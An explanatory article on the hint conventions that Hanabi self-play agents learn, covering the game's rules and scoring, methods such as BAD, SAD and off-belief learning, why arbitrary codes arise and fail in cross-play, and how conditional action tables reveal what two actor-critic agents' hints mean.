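# What conventions Hanabi self-play agents actually learn

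## What is Hanabi, and why do its players need conventions?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players by the French designer Antoine Bauza. It appeared in 2010 and won the Spiel des Jahres, the best-known German board game prize, in 2013. The players build five sequences of cards, one in each colour, and share a single score. The game is hard because players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand except their own. They learn about their own cards only from what their partners do, mainly from a small supply of hints.

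*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for artificial intelligence. Agents that learn Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves develop uses for hints that are not in the rules. When one such agent points out its partner's red cards, the partner plays its newest card. Experienced human players also take hints to mean more than the rules specify, though usually in a different way.

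### The two-player game

The deck has 50 cards in five colours (red, yellow, green, blue and white). Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. With two players, each holds five cards. The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives, and on every turn a player must do one of the following:

- Play a card. If it is the next one in its colour's sequence, starting from 1, it joins the sequence and the team gains a point. If not, the card is lost and so is a life. A successful 5 also earns back a hint token.
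- Discard a card. This earns back one hint token, and the rules forbid it while the team still has all eight.
- Give a hint, at the cost of one token. The player names a colour or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that has it.

After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card. The game ends when all five sequences are complete, when the players lose their third life, or when each player has taken one last turn after the deck runs out.

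A colour hint points out all the partner's cards of one colour, and a rank hint all the cards of one number. Both also give negative information, since "your second and fourth cards are red" means that the other three are not. Versions of the game differ on whether a hint may touch no cards. Board Game Arena, a large online games site, allows "you have no red card" according to its help page, *Gamehelphanabi*, but the Hanabi Learning Environment, research software from Bard and colleagues, does not. An agent trained in that environment can therefore use "red" as a signal only when its partner holds a red card.

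Hints are scarce. Bard and colleagues calculated that a two-player team can give at most 29 in a game. The team wants to play 25 of the 50 cards, which leaves 25 it could discard to regain hint tokens. But when the deck runs out, the players still hold ten cards and can play at most two of them, so at least eight of the unwanted cards can't be discarded for a usable token. That leaves at most 17 discards. Adding the eight starting tokens and four from completed colours (the fifth comes too late to use) gives 29. It usually takes two hints to identify both the colour and the number of one card. A single hint may touch several cards, but there still aren't enough to identify all 25 by hints alone, so players have to act on cards they only partly know.

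### Strict and partial scoring

A perfect game scores 25 points. Published averages can be hard to compare because researchers score lost games differently. According to the published rulebook, *Hanabi*, the players lose when they run out of their three lives, so strict scoring counts such a game as zero. Under partial scoring, which much of the earlier research used, the team keeps the points it had already made.

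Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that the same agent scores 24.174 points under partial scoring and 23.917 under strict scoring. That difference, about a quarter of a point, is larger than the gaps between the best agents. The choice of scoring can also reverse a ranking. FireFlower, a program whose rules David Wu wrote by hand, scores 23.37 to 23.09 for SmartBot, another hand-written program, when lost games keep their points, but 22.56 to SmartBot's 22.99 under strict scoring.

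The scoring scheme also affects what an agent learns, since an agent that keeps its points after losing all its lives has less reason to protect the last one. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, suggest this as a reason why the agent of Foerster and colleagues has a lower strict average than their own, even though it reaches a perfect score more often, in 58.6% of its games. When copies of one agent play together, few games end with all lives lost, so the two schemes give similar averages. With unfamiliar partners, many games end that way, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which scheme produced it.

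### Literal content and inference

Foerster and colleagues distinguish two levels of meaning in a hint. The first is its literal content, which tells a player which cards have the named colour or number and which do not. They write that this content "would be equally meaningful if provided by a random agent". The second comes from the player's choice to give this hint rather than take some other action.

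Suppose the only card on the table is a yellow 1. Ben holds, from oldest to newest, a blue 4, a yellow 1, a green 3, a white 4 and a red 1. His partner Ann tells him that his newest card is red.

Ben now knows from the hint's literal meaning that his newest card is red and the other four are not. If he sees no red cards in Ann's hand or among the discards, his newest card could be any of the ten red cards, only three of which are 1s. If he played it based on that information alone, he would have a seven in ten chance of losing a life.

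Ben should still play the card if he considers why Ann gave the hint. She can see the card, and she used one of eight tokens to tell him about it. Telling him about a red 4 this early would have little point, so the card is very probably the red 1. Ben can also learn from the kind of hint she chose, as Bard and colleagues show in a similar example. "You have a 1" would have been the more obvious way to point out a playable card. Ann's choice of colour suggests that a rank hint would also have pointed to a 1 that he must not play, and he does have a useless second yellow 1.

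*The Convention Gap* (2026) measures the difference between these two readings. Its convention gap is the failure rate that literal content predicts for card plays, minus the actual failure rate. If plays like Ben's nearly always succeeded, the gap for them would be close to 70 percentage points. The human data include 9,017 card plays by 155 people in two-player games on the website hanab.live.

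Ben and Ann need no prior agreement for any of this. Bard and colleagues observe that beginners confidently play partly identified cards in their first game. But the inference can be wrong, because Ann might be a cautious player who likes to give information early, in which case the red card could be a 4. A convention removes the doubt. In *Hanabi*, the player and bot author Will defines a convention as an agreement about an action that "signals more information than is explicitly given". His simplest example is a "1" hint at the start of the game. Literally, the hint guarantees only that at least one of the cards is playable, since two of them might share a colour. Players come to treat it as an instruction to play all of them, and trust their partner to step in if one is a duplicate, so one hint token conveys what would otherwise take several.

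Learning agents do not explicitly agree on conventions, and their programs do not list any. Bard and colleagues call the word "convention" a convenient abstraction for what such agents do. For people and agents alike, a convention is best understood as a shared rule that lets a partner infer more from an action than its literal content. The rule can also give meaning to the absence of a signal. If your partner would certainly have warned you that a card was valuable, you can infer from their silence that it is safe to discard.

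### The conventions of human players

Casual groups need few conventions. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, remembers three habits from games at summer maths camps: play from left to right, take a hint to mean "play all", and try some form of a move called the finesse. Serious players use many more conventions. The best-documented set belongs to the H-Group, a community that plays on hanab.live. Most of its basic rules build on a few ideas that other players share.

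Under the conventions in H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a hint normally focuses on one card and usually means that the partner should expect to play it. If the hint does not touch the oldest unhinted card, the focus is the newest of the cards it newly touches. The other cards it touches should at least become useful later, because players avoid hinting cards that they will never want to play.

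By convention, players discard their oldest unhinted card first, and they call that card the "chop". Bellemare's *A Cooperative Benchmark* uses "discard your oldest card first" as its stock example of a convention. The rule is simple, and it makes sense because the partner has had the most turns to notice that card and save it with a hint. Both players also know in advance which card will be discarded next.

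A hint on the oldest unhinted card may therefore mean "save this" instead. The H-Group allows such a hint only for cards worth the token: 5s, certain 2s, and any card whose other copies are gone. Board Game Arena gives an example in which a player's oldest card is a white 2, the other white 2 has been discarded, and her partner tells her that the card is a 2. Every colour except white has its 1 on the table, so she cannot be sure that her 2 is playable. She finds the other white 2 in the discard pile and concludes that the hint means "save this", whereas the same hint on a newer card would have meant "play".

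The finesse gets two cards played for one hint. In its usual form, it needs three players. For example, if no blue card has been played and Cathy holds a blue 2, Alice can tell her that the card is blue. Cathy will assume it is the blue 1 and try to play it, which would cost a life. But Bob plays before Cathy, and he can see her 2 and no blue 1 anywhere. If Alice's hint was sound, he must hold the blue 1 himself, and by convention it is his newest unhinted card. He plays it, and Cathy's 2 becomes playable.

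With two players there is nobody in between, so this form is not possible. But a discard can prompt similar reasoning. Bellemare describes a player who discards a red 2 she knows is valuable, which leads her partner to conclude that he holds the other one. FireFlower has a rule of this kind for two-player games, along with rules for playing newer hinted cards first and discarding the oldest unprotected card, so it is a rough guide to what human-style conventions can achieve. Human teams are difficult to measure, partly because online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is no longer possible, so Bard and colleagues used programs like FireFlower for comparison.

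Under the basic rules, hints of every colour work the same way, and each is about the cards it touches. You could explain to a newcomer why any of these rules exists in terms of what the players know and want.

Some of the conventions people have invented are also arbitrary. In the H-Group's advanced play, a colour hint on a new 5 can, in certain positions, require the next player to play the second-newest unhinted card in their own hand, which has nothing to do with the 5. Some players even use codes based on modular arithmetic, though others disapprove. But human players write their arbitrary signals down, so strangers can learn them. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) draws on 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, all of which follow H-Group conventions. Without a shared list, people have the same trouble as machines. Board Game Arena warns its users that a game fails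 if teammates interpret hints very differently, and lets the host of a table display which convention applies.

### Self-play, cross-play and the four agents

The agents whose conventions researchers have documented in most detail all use reinforcement learning. Each agent starts as a neural network with random weights. It tries out actions, receives the points it scores as a reward, and adjusts its weights to make rewarding actions more likely. One complete training from a random start is a training run, which researchers often call a "seed", after the number that fixes its random choices. Two runs of the same method can end with different conventions.

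In self-play, copies of one agent fill every seat, in training or testing. Cross-play is a test that pairs agents from separate training runs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use it as an easy substitute for tests with people. They argue that if agents from two runs of the same method cannot play together, neither is likely to play well with an agent trained by a different method, let alone with a human. But success in cross-play does not imply success with people, because agents from two runs might share a code that no person would guess.

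Four agents supply most of the evidence:

- The actor-critic agent (ACHA) of Bard and colleagues has a recurrent network, which gives it a memory of the game so far. It learned from 20 billion turns of play, which Bellemare equates to about 166 million hours at a casual human pace.
- Rainbow, from the same study, adapts a method that had done well on Atari video games. It learned from 100 million turns and receives the accumulated hint information, but of the earlier actions it sees only the last.
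- The Bayesian action decoder (BAD) of Foerster and colleagues keeps a public belief, the probability distribution over hidden cards that anyone could compute from what all players have seen. After each action it rules out the hands with which the partner would have acted differently.
- The simplified action decoder (SAD) of Hu and Foerster does without that calculation. Agents in training sometimes act at random in order to explore, which muddles their signals, so SAD also shows the partner the greedy action, the one the agent rated best.

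In two-player self-play under strict scoring, the best runs average 20.64 points for Rainbow, 22.73 for ACHA, 23.92 for BAD and 24.01 for SAD.

Descriptions of these agents often refer to cards by their position in the hand, but sources number the positions differently. Tables from the Hanabi Learning Environment number the slots from 1 for the oldest card to 5 for the newest, and slot numbers below do the same. Foerster and colleagues likewise call the newest card the "last", but David Wu's commentary on BAD, printed in the same paper, calls it the "first". The H-Group, whose players put new cards on the left, calls it slot 1. A reader who misses these differences can mistake an agent that discards its newest card for one that discards its oldest, as human players usually do.

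## How does self-play turn an arbitrary signal into a shared code?

Nobody tells a learning agent what a "red" hint should mean beyond which cards are red. The agent has to learn from the score alone what to signal and how to read its partner's signals. A signal doesn't raise the score until the partner responds to it, and the partner has no reason to respond until the signal carries information. Foerster and colleagues built a game with this problem that is small enough to work out by hand.

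### A two-move game

Ann and Ben each receive a card, which is equally likely to be a 1 or a 2, and each sees only their own. Ann moves first and picks A, B or C. Ben sees her move but not her card, and then picks A, B or C himself. Their shared score depends on both cards and both moves:

| Ann's card, Ben's card | Ann plays A | Ann plays B | Ann plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 10 if Ben plays A, else 0 | 8 if Ben plays B, else 4 | 10 if Ben plays A, else 0 |
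| 1, 2 | 10 if Ben plays C, else 0 | 8 if Ben plays B, else 4 | 10 if Ben plays C, else 0 |
| 2, 1 | 10 if Ben plays C, else 0 | 8 if Ben plays B, else 4 | always 0 |
| 2, 2 | 10 if Ben plays A, else 0 | 8 if Ben plays B, else 4 | 10 if Ben plays A, else 0 |

If Ann and Ben always play B, they score 8 on every deal without communicating. To get 10, Ben has to play A when the two cards match and C when they differ, so he needs to know Ann's card. He can only learn it from her move.

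Suppose Ann plays C when she has a 1 and A when she has a 2. Ben can work out her card and choose the right reply, so they score 10 on every deal. The reverse code, A with a 1 and C with a 2, gives Ben just as much information but averages only 7.5, because C earns nothing when Ann has a 2 and Ben has a 1. Other solutions score in between. For example, if Ann plays A with a 1 and B with a 2, they average 9, scoring 10 half the time and 8 the other half.

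So only one code earns the full 10. The game therefore tests whether learners can find a code at all, not how they choose between codes of equal value.

The perfect code is hard to find because neither player can reach it alone. Suppose Ann and Ben have both settled on B. If Ann switches to the perfect code while Ben keeps playing B, their score drops from 8 to 0. If Ben abandons B while Ann keeps playing it, the score drops to 4. Either player would conclude that B was better. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*. If players take turns improving their strategies while the partner's stays fixed, they always reach a point where neither can gain by changing alone, but that point can be arbitrarily far from the best they could do together.

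### Why exploration blurs a signal

Learning agents escape such traps by exploring. An agent with exploration rate ε takes a random action with probability ε and its greedy action otherwise. Random actions can help it find a better strategy, but its partner can no longer tell a deliberate signal from an accident. Hu and Foerster derive how much this weakens the signal.

When Ben sees Ann take an action, he uses Bayes' rule to update his belief about the hidden cards. He multiplies the probability of each possible situation by the probability that Ann would have taken that action in it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If Ann never explores, the probability that she would have taken the action is 1 in situations where it is her greedy choice and 0 in all others, so Ben can rule out every situation in which she would have acted differently.

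Now suppose Ann explores, with n actions to choose from. In any situation at all, she has a chance of ε/n of taking a given action by accident. The factor becomes 1 − ε + ε/n where the action is her greedy choice and ε/n where it is not, so Ben can't cross anything out. His new belief is a mixture:

new belief = w × old belief + (1 − w) × belief after crossing out

where w = (ε/n) / (ε/n + (1 − ε)q)

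Here q is the probability, before Ben sees the action, that it is Ann's greedy choice. The weight w is the probability that the action was an accident. Ben learns everything the action can convey when ε = 0, because there are no accidents, and nothing when ε = 1, because every action is an accident.

Some numbers show when this matters. Suppose Ben's newest card has a 30% chance of being playable, Ann has 20 possible actions, and her greedy policy is to hint "red" exactly when that card is playable (ignoring, for simplicity, what the hint says literally). Compare this with a more specialised signal, which she sends only in a situation that has a 1% chance of arising. After seeing the signal, Ben should believe that it is true with the following probability:

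| Exploration rate | Signal for a 30% situation | Signal for a 1% situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 98.7% | 64.6% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 1% |

The common signal stays reliable under a good deal of noise, but the rare one is already unreliable at an exploration rate of 0.1, and at 0.5 it is more likely to be an accident than a message. Exploration therefore does the most damage to the specific messages that a sophisticated code would need. Hanabi players also have to interpret many actions in a row, so errors can accumulate.

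Agents can't stop exploring either, because they need to explore to find a code. As a compromise, Bard and colleagues set Rainbow's exploration rate to zero after a short initial phase, according to Hu and Foerster. That keeps exploration from adding noise to the signals, but it presumably leaves the agent with few chances to replace a mediocre code.

### BAD: exploring with rules instead of actions

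The Bayesian action decoder keeps the randomness but makes it public. The underlying idea comes from control theory. Sokota and colleagues explain it by imagining a coordinator who sees only what all the players can see and tells them how to act. Each player carries an identical copy of this coordinator. The copies receive the same public information, so they issue the same instructions, and the players need no further contact.

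In two-player Hanabi, a turn of Ann's works as follows:

1. Both players hold the same public belief, which begins with the card counts and the literal content of past hints.
2. The coordinator, a neural network, picks a complete rule that assigns an action to every hand Ben might hold. It can't see Ben's hand, so the rule has to cover all of them.
3. Ann looks at Ben's actual hand, finds the matching action and takes it.
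4. Ben knows the rule and sees the action. He crosses out every hand for which the rule prescribes something else. Ann does the same calculation, so they still share one belief.

An action's meaning depends on what the player would have done with other cards. In the two-move game, if Ann follows the rule "C with a 1, A with a 2", playing A raises the probability that she has a 2 from one half to certainty. If she follows the rule "always B", playing B leaves it at one half.

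BAD explores by trying a different rule at random. Both players choose it using the same random seed, shared before the game, so they always know which rule is in force. Ben can therefore decode an experimental signal as accurately as a familiar one. A good new code can raise the team's score immediately, without Ben first having to learn it gradually.

Hanabi is far too large for the exact version, because Ben could hold any of more than six million hands and a rule has to assign one of up to 20 actions to each. BAD's network produces action probabilities for one hand at a time instead of comparing whole rules. The shared seed then turns these probabilities into a definite action for each hand.

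BAD also approximates the belief, because there are 6.2 × 10¹³ possible combinations of the two starting hands, by Foerster and colleagues' count. It stores a separate probability distribution for each card, as though the cards were independent. After an action, it samples hands from the current belief (3,000 in training, 20,000 in the final test) and keeps those for which the rule gives the action the player took. If a blue 1 in the newest slot survives this filter more often than other cards do, its probability in that slot goes up. BAD also corrects for the limited number of copies of each card. Finally, it mixes in a 1% share of a belief based only on hints and card counts, to keep the calculation stable.

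This shortcut loses information about combinations of cards. If an action reveals that exactly one of Ben's two newest cards is playable, BAD can record only that each of them might be playable. Sokota and colleagues write that BAD's approximations prevent it from finding the best strategy even in games small enough to solve by trying every possibility.

Ben may cross out hands only if Ann follows the rule that his copy of the coordinator has picked. Self-play conceals this condition because a copy of the same agent always follows that rule. Any other partner would lead him to cross out hands that are still possible.

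### SAD: showing the partner the intended action

The simplified action decoder gets a similar benefit with a much simpler method. On every turn during training, Ann's network picks a greedy action and a second action that is sometimes random. Ann plays only the second, but Ben's network receives both. In the update above, only Ann's random actions stopped Ben from ruling out situations. The greedy action is never random, so every term containing ε drops out. Ann can try something new without obscuring what she would normally have signalled.

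This extra channel would be cheating in a real game, but the agents need it only during training. After that, Ann stops exploring and always takes her greedy action. Ben's network receives the action she takes in place of the additional input, so the players share no information that the rules forbid.

SAD's recurrent network has to learn from experience what the partner's greedy actions imply, because SAD does not calculate a public belief. Hu and Foerster think the network is unlikely to recover the exact probabilities, so they also tested a version with an auxiliary task, in which the network predicts hidden properties of the game. In Hanabi, it predicts whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown.

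The extra input clearly raises scores in the two-move game. With it, SAD averages 9.97 points over 100 runs. Independent Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and treats its partner as part of the environment, averages about 9.5, matching BAD. The halfway solutions are worth 9, so about half of the independent Q-learning runs may have got stuck on one of them, although the average alone can't establish that.

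SAD did less well in a broader test. Sokota and colleagues tried several methods on six tiny games, including this one, with 32 runs each. SAD solved four of the six games, independent Q-learning solved three, and learning with an exact public belief solved all six. Showing the partner the greedy action makes the signals clearer, but the players still have to change their strategies together, and SAD does not search through possible codes as BAD does.

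### The self-play scores

The published Hanabi scores for these methods are not all the same kind of number. Foerster and colleagues trained a population of BAD agents, in which weaker agents periodically copied the weights of stronger ones. They played 10,000 games with each agent and then tested the winner on another 100,000. This gives a fair estimate for the winning agent, but it says little about a typical one. Hu and Foerster trained 13 separate runs of each of their methods and reported both the average run and the best. All the scores below are for two players under strict scoring:

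| Method | Average of 13 runs | Best run | Perfect games, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.77 | 23.97 | 50.5% |
| Value decomposition | 23.83 | 23.96 | 50.3% |
| SAD | 23.87 | 24.01 | 52.4% |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.02 | 24.08 | 56.1% |
| BAD | not reported | 23.92 | 58.6% |

(Value decomposition estimates the value of a joint action as the sum of a contribution from each player. SAD builds on it.)

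SAD's best run beats the best BAD agent by 0.09 points. SAD's average run scores 0.05 points lower than that BAD agent, even though BAD's training used partial scoring.

The ordinary methods do surprisingly well. SAD's runs average only 0.04 points more than those of value decomposition, and each average has a standard error of 0.03, so the difference may well be noise. The auxiliary task adds more than the greedy action does. BAD's advantage is somewhat larger. It reached 24.174 under partial scoring, while a comparable recurrent network without the Bayesian update reached 23.919.

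With two players, plain self-play is already good at producing codes, and the special methods refine them. This may be because agents explored so little in these experiments. In Hu and Foerster's runs, exploration rates varied across parallel games from 0.1 to nearly zero. Most were below 0.01, where exploration only slightly blurs all but the rarest signals. The greedy action helps more with five players, raising the average score across runs from 21.18 to 22.06.

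### Why red and not green?

The methods so far explain how two agents can come to share a code, but not why a particular colour gets a particular meaning. Hanabi's rules treat the five colours identically. Each has the same ten cards and is worth the same five points, so relabelling the colours in any of the 120 possible ways leaves the game unchanged.

Hu and colleagues state that if both partners' strategies undergo the same relabelling, their expected score does not change. Suppose two agents use "red" to mean "play your newest card", and we swap red and green throughout both strategies. Every deal the original pair might face has an equally likely counterpart with red and green swapped, on which the new pair makes the corresponding moves and gets the same score. Both pairs therefore have the same average score, so training based only on score does not favour either code. If only one partner's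 strategy changes, this argument no longer applies, and the two may misread each other badly.

The 120 relabellings can produce fewer than 120 different codes, because colours can share a meaning. BAD, for example, uses both "red" and "yellow" for "play your newest card", so swapping them leaves that convention unchanged. A code that gave one meaning to red and yellow, another to white and blue, and a third to green would have 30 versions. If all five colours had the same meaning, there would be only one version.

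Symmetry also explains only the choice of colour. Ranks are not interchangeable, since each colour has three 1s but only one 5. Positions in the hand are not interchangeable either, because the newest card has had the least time to receive hints. An agent might have good reasons to develop some signal for "play your newest card" but no reason to choose red over another colour as that signal.

### How chance becomes a convention

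*Off-Belief Learning (2021)* uses a game to show what happens when two codes are equally good. Ann sees a pet, which is a cat or a dog, and Ben has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Ann can switch on a light that Ben sees, or leave it off, without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that he sees the pet himself, or end the game and take 1 point. Ben can decline to guess and take half a point.

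"On for cat" and "on for dog" would both earn the full 10 points. Suppose that Ben's random initial weights make him guess "cat" 51% of the time when the light is on and 49% of the time when it is off. If Ann has a cat, switching on the light earns 0.2 points on average (0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10), and leaving it off loses 0.2. Learning nudges her towards "on" for cats and, similarly, "off" for dogs. As she does this more consistently, the light becomes better evidence of a cat, so Ben does better by guessing "cat" when he sees it. That makes Ann's signal more valuable. If the two percentages had been swapped, the same steps would have produced the opposite code.

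Once the code is in place, neither player can do better by abandoning it alone. If Ann reversed her signals and Ben did not change his responses, they would go from gaining 10 points to losing 10. The code began as a difference of two percentage points and grew as each player adapted to the other.

In the *Off-Belief Learning* experiment, self-play agents split into two groups with opposite codes, scoring 10 with partners from their own group and −10 with the others. Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret past actions as if a fixed, simpler policy had taken them. With this method, Ann learned to remove the barrier instead, which earns only 5 points but earns them with any partner trained the same way. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, reduce the problem further, to a game in which two players score only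 if they choose the same one of two options. Either option works perfectly for agents that trained together, but agents that learned different ones score nothing.

Large language models that haven't been trained on the game have the same difficulty. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) paired Google's Gemini 3 Pro as Ann with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as Ben. Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2 called "on" for dog "the natural convention".

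In Hanabi, the same process could start from a hint. Early in training, an agent might play its newest card slightly more often after "red" than after "green", only because of its initial weights. When that card is playable, a "red" hint then leads to a successful play slightly more often, so the agent learns to give "red" more in those situations. This makes it safer for the partner to play the card after "red". Copies of one network commonly fill both seats, so each update changes the sender and the receiver together. A separate training run begins with different weights, and nothing makes it favour the same colour.

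The scores of mixed pairs fit this account. Hu and colleagues trained 12 SAD agents, which averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. The agents also differed in network design, so chance may not be the only cause of the gap. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, using four runs of a standard actor-critic method that differed only in random seed. These agents averaged 24.51 with copies of themselves and 15.45 with one another.

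### When chance does not decide

That last result depends on a single training setting. The method of Forkel and colleagues includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its choices over many actions during training. Raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 barely changed the self-play score, from 24.51 to 24.48, but raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45. In these tests, the agents always took the action they had given the highest probability, so the randomness of training no longer lowered their scores.

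One of their examples shows why noise has this effect. Two players choose simultaneously among three options. If both choose the first, or both the second, they get 2 points. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 2. If either chooses the third, they get 1. The first option is better than the safe third one only if the partner picks it more than three times as often as the second. Two agents that behave predictably can pass that threshold by chance and settle on the first option. If the bonus makes them vary their choices enough, neither favours the first or second option strongly enough, and both learn to prefer the third.

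Forkel and colleagues prove that in any cooperative game of this kind, if the bonus is large enough, training converges to the same joint strategy from every starting point, and that strategy treats symmetric options alike. The proof assumes idealised training that follows the exact gradient and stores separate probabilities for every situation. It does not cover neural networks that learn from samples, although the Hanabi results follow the predicted pattern.

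Noise that makes any code harder to learn can especially hinder arbitrary ones. An accidental preference for "red" has to grow as the agents adapt to each other, and it can't grow if their behaviour stays too random for either to rely on it. Colour shuffling targets this preference more directly by giving the partners different colour labels.

Agents can lose very little by giving up arbitrary codes, as the 0.03-point difference in self-play suggests, but the loss varies between games. In a version of the pet game where removing the barrier subtracts 8 points, the best strategy without an arbitrary code is still to remove it, for a net gain of 2. With enough noise to prevent arbitrary codes, however, Ann can't trust Ben to name even a pet he can see, so she learns to end the game for 1 point.

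In two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues needed a much larger bonus to make runs compatible when the agents' networks had no memory of earlier observations. They suggest that such agents struggle to work out what a partner intends and have to communicate through highly specialised conventions.

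## What do hints mean to the actor-critic and Rainbow agents?

Researchers have to infer an agent's conventions from how it plays. Bard and colleagues tabulated how often each action followed each of the partner's actions for two ACHA agents and three Rainbow agents, each from a separate training run. The two ACHA agents use the same hints for quite different purposes, while the three Rainbow agents mostly use them in the same way.

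### How to read a conditional action table

A player in two-player Hanabi can do 20 things: discard from any of five slots, play from any of five slots, name any of five colours or name any of five ranks. A conditional action table has a row for each of these actions and a column for each action the partner might take next. The entries are percentages. A final row gives the overall frequency of each action. Here is a small part of the table for the first ACHA agent:

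| Last action | Partner discards second-newest card | Partner plays oldest card | Partner plays newest card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint "red" | 38% | 16% | 0% |
| Hint "1" | 0% | 9% | 64% |
| Any action | 10% | 8% | 9% |

The comparison with the last row matters because some actions are common whatever came before. For example, the second ACHA agent discards its newest card 31% of the time after its partner discards the oldest. This is probably what the agent does when it has received no instruction, not a reply to the discard, since it does the same after 25 to 33% of its partner's plays. The first agent's response to "red" is different, because it then discards its second-newest card almost four times as often as it does overall.

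The overall frequency of an action is the average of its column, weighted by how often each row occurs:

share of action B = sum over all actions A of (share of A × chance that B follows A)

This makes it possible to trace an action back to its triggers. Colour hints make up about 14% of the first agent's actions. Multiplying the frequency of each colour by the response to it accounts for nearly 6 of the 10 percentage points in the first column, so more than half of all discards from that slot come straight after a colour hint. (The published entries are whole percentages, so sums like this are approximate.)

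### What the tables leave out

The tables average over every situation in which an action occurs, so they can't show whether an agent's response to a hint is random or depends on the cards. After "red", the first ACHA agent discards its second-newest card in 38% of cases and plays one of its two oldest cards in another 30%. The choice probably depends on the cards, because an older card has had more time to receive a rank hint, and learning its colour may show that it is playable.

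A strong convention can barely show up in an average. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, studied a series of five off-belief learning agents, each trained to interpret past actions as if the previous agent in the series had taken them. When the fifth agent played a card that had received a hint on some earlier turn, the convention gap was only 6.4 percentage points on average. But the gap was about 62 points for the cards in that group whose colour, but not rank, the agent had learned at least two actions before. This was larger than the gap for cards played immediately after a colour hint.

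That result also shows a limitation of looking only at consecutive actions. If a player receives a hint and acts on it two turns later, a conditional action table counts the response under whatever the partner did in between. Fukushima and Puphal blocked their agent from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it. Many of the plays simply moved to a later turn, and the share of plays using cards with earlier hints rose from 34% to 66%. In a table of consecutive actions, the convention would seem to have disappeared, although most of it had survived.

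It is also hard to tell from action counts whether a response needs a convention. *Off-Belief Learning* reports that the first agent in an off-belief series, which learns to rely only on the literal content of hints, still plays many cards when it knows only their rank. The paper explains that this is often sensible. Early in the game, almost any 1 is playable. Later, a player may know that a card is either the red 3 or the green 3 when a 3 is the next card needed in both colours. So a table in which a hint of "1" usually leads to a play is not by itself evidence that the hint has a private meaning.

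*The Convention Gap* avoids this problem by comparing how often plays succeed with how often the literal content of hints predicts they will. The conditional action tables have no such baseline because they don't include the cards. But a gap can appear without a shared convention, because a partner who prefers to hint playable cards will make plays succeed more often than literal content predicts. The gap also covers only plays, so it would not directly measure a convention about discards.

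*The Convention Gap* also uses the distinction between positive signalling, in which a message depends on what the sender sees, and positive listening, in which it changes what the receiver does. The tables measure only listening. They show that a "red" hint changes the partner's next move, but they do not show which cards the partner held at the time.

Still, comparing the colours is a useful test. Hanabi's rules treat all five colours alike, so a player who used only the literal content of hints, and had no favourite colours, would respond to "red" and "green" the same way on average. If the rows for two colours differ greatly, the difference must come from something the agent has learned. Similar rows don't show that the agent uses only literal content, because agents can also give all five colours the same private meaning.

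### Two ACHA agents, two codes

The table below gives the main responses of the two ACHA agents. Slot 1 holds the oldest card and slot 5 the newest.

| Partner's last action | First agent's response | Second agent's response |
|---|---|---|
| Hint "red" | discards slot 4 (38%) | plays slot 5 (97%) |
| Hint "yellow" | discards slot 4 (45%) | plays slot 2 (94%) |
| Hint "green" | discards slot 4 (37%) | plays slot 4 (99%) |
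| Hint "white" | discards slot 4 (44%) | plays slot 4 (98%) |
| Hint "blue" | discards slot 4 (44%) | plays slot 2 (95%) |
| Hint "1" | plays slot 5 (64%) | plays slot 3 (73%) or slot 1 (23%) |
| Hint "2" | plays slot 5 (42%) or slot 4 (22%) | plays slot 1 (47%) or slot 5 (44%) |
| Hint "3" | plays slot 4 (26%) or slot 5 (24%) | plays slot 1 (43%) or discards it (28%) |
| Hint "4" | plays slot 4 (55%) or slot 5 (31%) | discards slot 2 (32%) or plays slot 1 (17%) |
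| Hint "5" | plays slot 4 (55%) | plays slot 5 (97%) |
| Discard from slot 3 | nothing above 10% | plays slot 1 (53%) |
| Discard from slot 4 | nothing above 12% | plays slot 2 (71%) |
| Discard from slot 5 | plays slot 4 (42%) | discards slot 5 (31%) |

The first agent responds in much the same way to a hint of any colour. It often discards its second-newest card and almost never plays either of its two newest cards. Bard and colleagues describe the hint as indicating that the second-newest card "can likely be discarded". Comparing colours can't confirm that reading, since the responses to all five are alike. But a colour hint can touch cards anywhere in the hand, and its literal content gives no obvious reason to single out the second-newest one. After a colour hint, the agent discards its newest card only 1% of the time, although it usually knows least about that card.

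The second agent passes the colour test easily. The partner plays its newest card after a red hint, its second-newest after green or white, and its second-oldest after yellow or blue, with response rates of 94 to 99%. When two colours share a meaning, the sender can use one if the partner holds no card of the other. Averaging can hide very little at these rates. The ACHA network also receives a label for its seat, which would allow each seat to use its own code, but the rates leave almost no room for that.

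Ranks are not interchangeable the way colours are, so differences between the rank rows need more careful interpretation. The first agent always plays a card after "1", which is partly just sensible. Its response to "5" is harder to explain by the hint's literal meaning. A 5 is playable only after the other four cards of its colour, yet the agent plays a card after "5" about 69% of the time, usually its second-newest.

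The second agent's use of "5" is clearer still. This is its most common hint, at 8% of all actions, and the partner then plays their newest card 97% of the time. These plays make up over a fifth of all the agent's plays. If the cards were really 5s, nearly every 5 in the game would have to be played as the newest card in a hand, just after a hint. A much simpler explanation is that "5", like "red", means "play your newest card", whatever its rank.

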